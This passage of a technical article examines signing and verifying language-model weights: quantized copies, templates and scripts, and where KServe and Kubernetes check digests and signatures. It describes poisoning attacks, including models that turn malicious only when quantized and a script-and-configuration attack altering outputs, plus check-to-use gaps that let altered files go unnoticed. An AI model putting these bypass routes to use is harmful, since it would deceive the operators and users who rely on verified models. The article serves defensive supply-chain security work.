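The record has no field for the importance matrix or the environment. The program's digest is useful to someone who has the same program and a machine that can run it, but it doesn't show someone with a different kind of machine how to build an equivalent program.

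A verifier can use the error figures to reject a copy that differs too much from the original. Sharif recommends that each implementation set its own limits but suggests no values. Even well-chosen limits would miss some edits, because they must allow for the errors that ordinary rounding causes. In the earlier example, the largest error was 0.03, when −0.27 became −0.3. If another block in the same layer has a scale of 0.01, changing one of its codes by one would move the weight by only 0.01 and leave the layer's largest error at 0.03. Liu and Tsai didn't test the draft's measures, but they warn that targeted edits like theirs could pass a check of this kind.

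Sharif says the threats the framework addresses include models that turn malicious only when quantized, and quotes a success rate of 88.7% for such attacks without naming the study. Error limits are unlikely to help, because the attacker has prepared the source weights so that an ordinary conversion, with ordinary errors, makes the model malicious.

For now, extending formats that developers already use may be more practical. Liu and Tsai point out that SLSA's provenance records have general fields for a build's dependencies and settings. These could hold the importance matrix and the environment if a standard made them compulsory for quantized models.

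### Templates, scripts and configuration

In Sharif's draft, the signature on the source weights covers only the tensors, so it would remain valid if someone replaced the conversation template. A GGUF file contains the weights, tokenizer and template, so a signature over the whole file protects all three. However, Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors in their trial, because the conversion program can write a local file path into the metadata. Matching tensors do not show whether the template was changed, so a verifier has to compare the template separately with the developer's original.

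*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* deals with changes to the model file itself, but an attacker may not need to modify that file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attack in which a malicious developer republishes an unmodified model with a script and a configuration file that together alter the responses users see. The experiments inserted harmless text, such as a banner, into the output of 15 models.

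On the five most recent models, the altered text appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence. With partial signing, which covered the weights or software packages but not the script and configuration, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. The drop is odd, because a check that ignores the altered files shouldn't affect what they do. The paper attributes rates below 100% to output formatting, parsing and filtering, but that doesn't explain why signing other files would lower the rate. The figures are good evidence that partial signing doesn't block the attack, but they don't reliably measure how much it helps.

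The paper argues that signing and checking the whole bundle would stop the attack. It infers this from how signatures work and doesn't measure it. The argument is sound if the bundle includes the script and the signer hasn't set the tool to ignore the relevant files.

That second condition is easy to miss because the script that builds prompts and formats responses often belongs to an application and sits in a different folder from the checkpoint. An OMS signature over the model's folder could then stay valid after somebody changes the script. The attack also worked with models that run on their developers' servers, such as GPT-5.4-mini, without changing any of the developers' files. A company that builds a product on such a model can't sign the weights, but it can sign its own templates, scripts and settings.

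The paper also proposes a defence for scripts that people may reformat after release. Before computing a script's digest, the software removes comments and extra spaces, including any at the start of a line, so that harmless edits don't cause a rejection. This is risky for Python, where the spaces at the start of a line determine what the program does. For example:

```
if approved:             if approved:
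    write_log()              write_log()
    load_model()         load_model()
```

The program on the left loads the model only if someone has approved it, while the one on the right always loads it. The two differ only in the spaces at the start of each line, so a hash that ignores those spaces would give them the same digest. Hashing the exact bytes, as OMS does, avoids this problem, but every cosmetic change then requires a new signature.

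### Evaluating one format and serving another

The safest course for a developer is to make the compressed copy first and run the final evaluations on it, with the same template and settings customers will get. That copy is then the reviewed checkpoint, and servers can pin its digest.

If the evaluators tested the full-precision model but the developer serves a compressed copy, the developer has to show that the copy came from the reviewed weights and that it behaves acceptably. Recomputing the copy can show only that it came from those weights. Schnabl and colleagues' test scores for full and compressed versions of Llama 3.1 suggest that the two versions can perform quite differently.

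| What happened | Signature on the copy | Recomputation from the reviewed weights | Tests on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer converted the reviewed weights honestly | Valid | Match | Show how the copy performs |
| Ana altered the weights during the conversion | Valid | Mismatch | May reveal the change |
| Ana converted a different checkpoint | Valid | Mismatch | May reveal the swap |
| The reviewed weights turn malicious only when quantized | Valid | Match | May reveal the malicious behaviour |

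Recomputation should be easier for a developer than for outsiders, because the developer can keep the conversion program, importance matrix and settings. Liu and Tsai ran each of 16 combinations of platform, build and compression type ten times, and each combination produced the same digest every time. A team that doesn't report to Ana could therefore repeat a conversion on the same kind of machine and expect an exact match.

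These results are for llama.cpp, which converts models on CPUs, and a large developer may use something else. Liu and Tsai didn't test methods that run on GPUs, and think these may not give repeatable results. If they don't, the developer might have to rely on an attestation from the system that ran the conversion.

A developer that serves a model in several formats needs a separate digest for each. Running every evaluation on every format could be expensive, so the developer might run the full set on one format and a shorter set on the others. The shorter set should include the safety tests, because an attacker could prepare weights that behave maliciously in only one format.

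## Where the signature is checked and what checking costs

A pinned digest or a signature protects a model only if a program checks the files against it and rejects any that don't match. Checking early keeps bad files out of storage but leaves more time for somebody to replace good ones afterward. If the check happens late, the program has to read a very large model while customers wait for it.

### Five places for the check

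| Place | What the check can stop | What can still go wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to a hub | A release that doesn't match its signature | An intruder at the hub replaces the files |
| Download | Files that someone changed at the hub or in transit | Someone changes the company's own copy |
| Admission to a cluster | A service that refers to an unapproved model | The server fetches different files later |
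| Loading into memory | Files that someone changed in storage | Someone changes the weights in memory |
| During service | Changes since the last check | An attacker changes the model and restores it between checks |

A cluster is a group of servers that run as one system, and admission is when the cluster accepts a request to start a program.

### How KServe delivers a model

In July 2026 Kliukovkin published a study of these choices in KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes. A team writes a deployment specification that includes the model's address. Kubernetes then starts a pod, a group of programs that share a machine and some storage. Usually a helper called the storage initializer first downloads the model, and the model server starts once the download finishes.

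KServe can also deliver a model as a container image, the kind of package Kubernetes already uses for programs. The times below run from the pod's start to its first prediction, for 140 GB of files (70 billion weights at two bytes each).

| Delivery path | First start on a machine | Later start on the same machine | Can admission tie the address to the bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image that Kubernetes attaches as a storage volume | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds | Yes |
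| Image that runs beside the model server | 77 minutes | 15.8 seconds | Yes |
| Image that the storage initializer fetches | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Plain files from online storage | 39 minutes | 41 minutes | No |

Images take longer than plain files to load the first time because the machine writes the package to disk and then unpacks it onto the same disk. The machine then keeps a copy of the image, but it has to download plain files at every start.

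A real language model would take longer than the 11.7 seconds. The test server loaded a tiny model and never had to read the random data that made up the rest of the 140 GB. The test disk could deliver at most about 131 MB per second, so reading all 140 GB would have taken about 18 minutes. Therefore, no program can have hashed the whole stored copy before a later start. Someone who altered that copy on the machine's disk could expect the change to go unnoticed on this path.

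### Why admission can't cover a later download

Many companies already check the signatures on their programs at admission. This works for a container image because the specification can name the image by digest, and admission relies on the same software that fetches the image. The specification can also use a tag such as "latest", which somebody can move to another image. Kubernetes' *KEP-5365* notes that image volumes accept either a digest or a tag. Kliukovkin adds that today's admission tools need custom configuration even to find references to these volumes.

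Plain files don't have this protection. Suppose a specification points to `s3://models/assistant`. At 10:00 an admission check examines the files there, finds the reviewed digest 9b07 and accepts the pod. At 10:01 an attacker replaces the files, and at 10:02 the storage initializer downloads files the check never examined, with digest d8a1.

Admission software could write the digest 9b07 into the specification, but some program would still have to check the downloaded files against it. Kliukovkin wants the storage initializer to do this check, since it is the last part of the platform that handles every downloaded byte. KServe already decrypts confidential models at the same point. The proposed check would accept a pinned digest, an OMS signature or both. In July 2026 the proposal was still under review and not part of KServe.

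### The cost of hashing 140 GB

Kliukovkin also timed SHA-256 hashing during and after a download:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% at both sizes. Hashing afterwards added 7% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger one.

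The 53% mostly reflects a slow disk. The second pass over the larger model took 1,186 seconds and ran at about 118 MB per second, which is close to the disk's limit. Much of the smaller model was probably still in the machine's 32 GB of memory, and its second pass ran at about 1 GB per second. A company with faster disks should lose much less than 53%.

But with faster storage, hashing during the download also adds more time. It added almost none here because the data arrived at only 63 MB per second. If storage delivered 5 GB per second, the model would arrive in 28 seconds, but one processor core hashing at 1 GB per second would need 140 seconds. Eight cores could hash it in about 18 seconds if the signer had divided the files into shards, as OMS allows.

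All these tests ran on one cloud machine, which also hosted the storage service. They used random data in place of weights, which is reasonable because neither compresses well. Kliukovkin didn't time the signature check itself, but *Sentry* gives an idea of how long the arithmetic takes. Signing a short statement with a single digest took about 9 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and checking 128 signatures at once took 128 milliseconds. Keyless signatures may add network requests to Sigstore's services, which Kliukovkin expects to take the same time whatever the model's size.

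The standard OMS tool hashes files already on disk, so a company that runs it after each download has to make a second pass over the data. To avoid this, its engineers would have to build the hashing into the download program.

### Failing closed and warning

Kliukovkin proposes an "enforce" mode that fails closed, meaning the model server doesn't start if the digest is wrong, the signature is missing, the verifier can't reach the keys it needs, or the checking program crashes. If the server skipped the check when the signature was missing, an attacker who could write to storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature file.

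However, the same attacker can stop new servers from starting by damaging one file. Kliukovkin considers this the right trade-off, and it usually is, because an outage is easier to notice and repair than a backdoored model in service. Ordinary faults can also block a launch. During the tests, the storage initializer ran out of memory on the 140 GB model, and the system kept killing it until Kliukovkin quadrupled its memory limit. An engineer who meets a fault like this during an outage will be tempted to turn the check off, so a company should test the check on its largest models before enforcing it.

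The proposal also has a "warn" mode, which starts the server even if verification fails and records the failure in the service's status, an event and a metric. A company with hundreds of unsigned models could use it to find out which ones would fail, then switch to enforcement one team at a time. In warn mode, a malicious model can answer customers before anyone reads the warning, so Kliukovkin wants the mode to have a time limit.

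### The gap between check and use

Even a strict check applies only to the bytes the program read, at the moment it read them, so a file can change between the check and its use without being detected. Security engineers call this weakness "time of check to time of use".

In Kliukovkin's design, the storage initializer checks the model once and leaves it on storage shared by the whole pod. The model server can't write there, but a malicious program in the same pod or an administrator who opens a command line inside it could. If the model server crashes and restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the initializer again, so the server loads whatever files are there. Hashing during the download, the method with the least overhead, leaves slightly more room for undetected changes because it checks the bytes as they arrive, not the files later stored on disk.

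The code that loads a model can have the same flaw. Spoczynski and Melara include a sample loader for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. In simplified form it does this:

```
data  = read("model.pt")
check(data)
model = load("model.pt")
```

The last line opens the file a second time, so someone who replaces `model.pt` after the first line runs can get an unchecked model loaded even though the check succeeded. Loading the model from `data` would prevent this. Unless the caller supplies signers' keys, the sample also marks the model as verified without comparing its digest with an expected value.

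Repeating the check while the model is in use limits how long a change can go unnoticed. Sigstore's add-on for Kubernetes has a prototype mode that does this, and Spoczynski and Melara show a monitoring command that checks a model every 30 seconds. One core hashing 1 GB per second couldn't keep up with that schedule for a 140 GB model, which would take it 140 seconds to hash. Rechecking the files on disk would also miss changes to weights that the server has already loaded.

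### Hashing on graphics processors

Two research projects from October 2025 try to narrow the gap by hashing the weights on the graphics processor that will run them. Some systems send weights straight from storage to the graphics processor, so the main processor never handles the bytes and can't hash them. The first project, *Sentry*, from Purdue University, hashes the weights after they arrive on the graphics processor.

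SHA-256 normally works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. This leaves most of a graphics processor idle, because it is built to do thousands of calculations at once. Sentry instead cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at the same time, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree like Rekor's.

The test models had between 60 million and 1.6 billion weights and took up between 270 MB and 8.6 GB. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, the fastest version generally hashed them 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The 269-fold speedup was for SHA-3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256, the speedup on that card was at most about 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. It reached 52 times on an A100, a data-centre card. The fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the largest model, while a simpler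 one needed enough for a second copy of all the weights.

These results are promising, but the largest model was only about a sixteenth of the size of the one in Kliukovkin's tests. The direct route from storage also ran in a compatibility mode that still passed the data through the main processor's memory. Anyone adopting Sentry would have to deal with some practical differences from OMS as well:

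- Its digest comes from a tree of blocks, so it doesn't match the ordinary SHA-256 digest of a weights file. The publisher has to sign the new digest too.
- It hashes the tensors in memory. The tokenizer, configuration and conversation template need a separate check.
- It copies the private key into the graphics processor's memory to sign, so it can't use a key that never leaves a hardware device.

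*Sentry* also assumes an honest verifier. An administrator who controls the server could remove the check or ignore its result.

The second project, by Spoczynski and Melara at Intel Labs, is meant to deal with this eventually. They wrote SHA-256 and SHA-384 code for Intel's graphics processors and connected it to PyTorch and their Atlas framework. They say it cuts the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they publish no timings to support this.

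Some of their other numbers make the claim hard to accept. They estimate that ordinary processors would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each. At that rate, 100 GB would take 36 to 72 seconds, so the starting point would be about a minute, not several. They also promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but they give the speed of the connection to the graphics processor as 32 GB per second, so moving a gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds. The promise could hold only for weights already in the graphics processor's memory.

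Spoczynski and Melara say that the hashing code and the PyTorch connection work on current hardware. The hardware can't prove that the check ran or protect it from tampering until TDX Connect is available, an Intel technology that would extend a trusted execution environment to the graphics processor.

### The Sigstore model validation operator

The Kubernetes add-on that Sigstore introduced, called the model validation operator, checks a model just before a pod's main program starts. It works like this:

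1. A team signs a model with the OMS tool and puts the files and signature on storage that the cluster can reach.
2. The team writes a short settings file with the location of the model, the location of its signature, and the identity or key to accept.
3. The team adds a particular label to every pod that should have its model checked.
4. When Kubernetes creates a pod with that label, the operator inserts a checking program that runs first.
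5. If the check succeeds, the main program starts. If it fails, the pod doesn't start.

This means a company doesn't have to change its model server, but if an engineer forgets the label, the model isn't checked and no error appears. Adding the label to a running pod does nothing until Kubernetes recreates the pod. In the version Sigstore described, each namespace (a section of the cluster, often belonging to one team) could have only one settings file, which is awkward for a team that serves models from several publishers.

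Kliukovkin objects that the operator checks files already in place and has no information about how KServe downloads them. The operator also can't pin a digest, so an attacker could replace the current model with an older signed one.

Sigstore described the operator as an early proof of concept and alpha software. Red Hat now distributes it in its software catalogue. Sigstore's plans include rejecting unsigned models at admission, setting rules for whole clusters, and checking signed model packages without downloading the full files.

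### Whoever writes the specification

The operator and the proposed KServe check both enforce whatever the deployment settings specify. In Kliukovkin's threat model, whoever writes those settings is trusted, and access controls protect the settings.

An engineer who can edit the specification on their own could therefore bypass even a three-signer rule by changing which signer is accepted or removing the check.

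CoSAI lets the consumer of a model decide which trust policies to enforce. Inside a company, the consumer is in practice whoever can change these settings, so the power to set policy needs as much protection as the power to sign. Setting policy is also easier to supervise than signing, because a specification is a short text file in which a reviewer can see a changed digest or signer's name. SLSA's two-person rule for source code would suit policy changes well.

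### Hubs, frameworks and developers' own servers

Published checks are mostly optional. Sigstore planned for publishers to upload the signing certificate and proof of the log entry with each model, so that both hubs and users could verify it. Kaggle's prototype checks signatures at the hub, but the hub also creates them. Some hubs list a checksum for each file if the provider supplies one, but *Sentry* points out that readers have no sure way to confirm such information.

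Users generally have to check a model by hand. IBM tells users of its Granite models to fetch the large weight files, install the OMS tool and run a command. This protects them at download, but they have to run the command again to detect later changes to their copy.

Machine-learning frameworks don't check signatures themselves. *Sentry* attributes attacks on models to the lack of any authenticity check in existing machine-learning systems, and both GPU projects had to add their own checks to PyTorch. An engineer who loads a model without such a check shouldn't assume that anything has verified its signature.

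Much less is public about the servers of developers with closed weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have described limits on access to weights, but outsiders can't tell from those descriptions whether a server compares a model with a reviewed digest before loading it. An auditor with access could find out by changing one byte in a copy of a checkpoint and asking the developer to start an isolated test server with it, using the same settings as the production servers. If the server starts, the check is missing, only warns, or doesn't cover the changed file.
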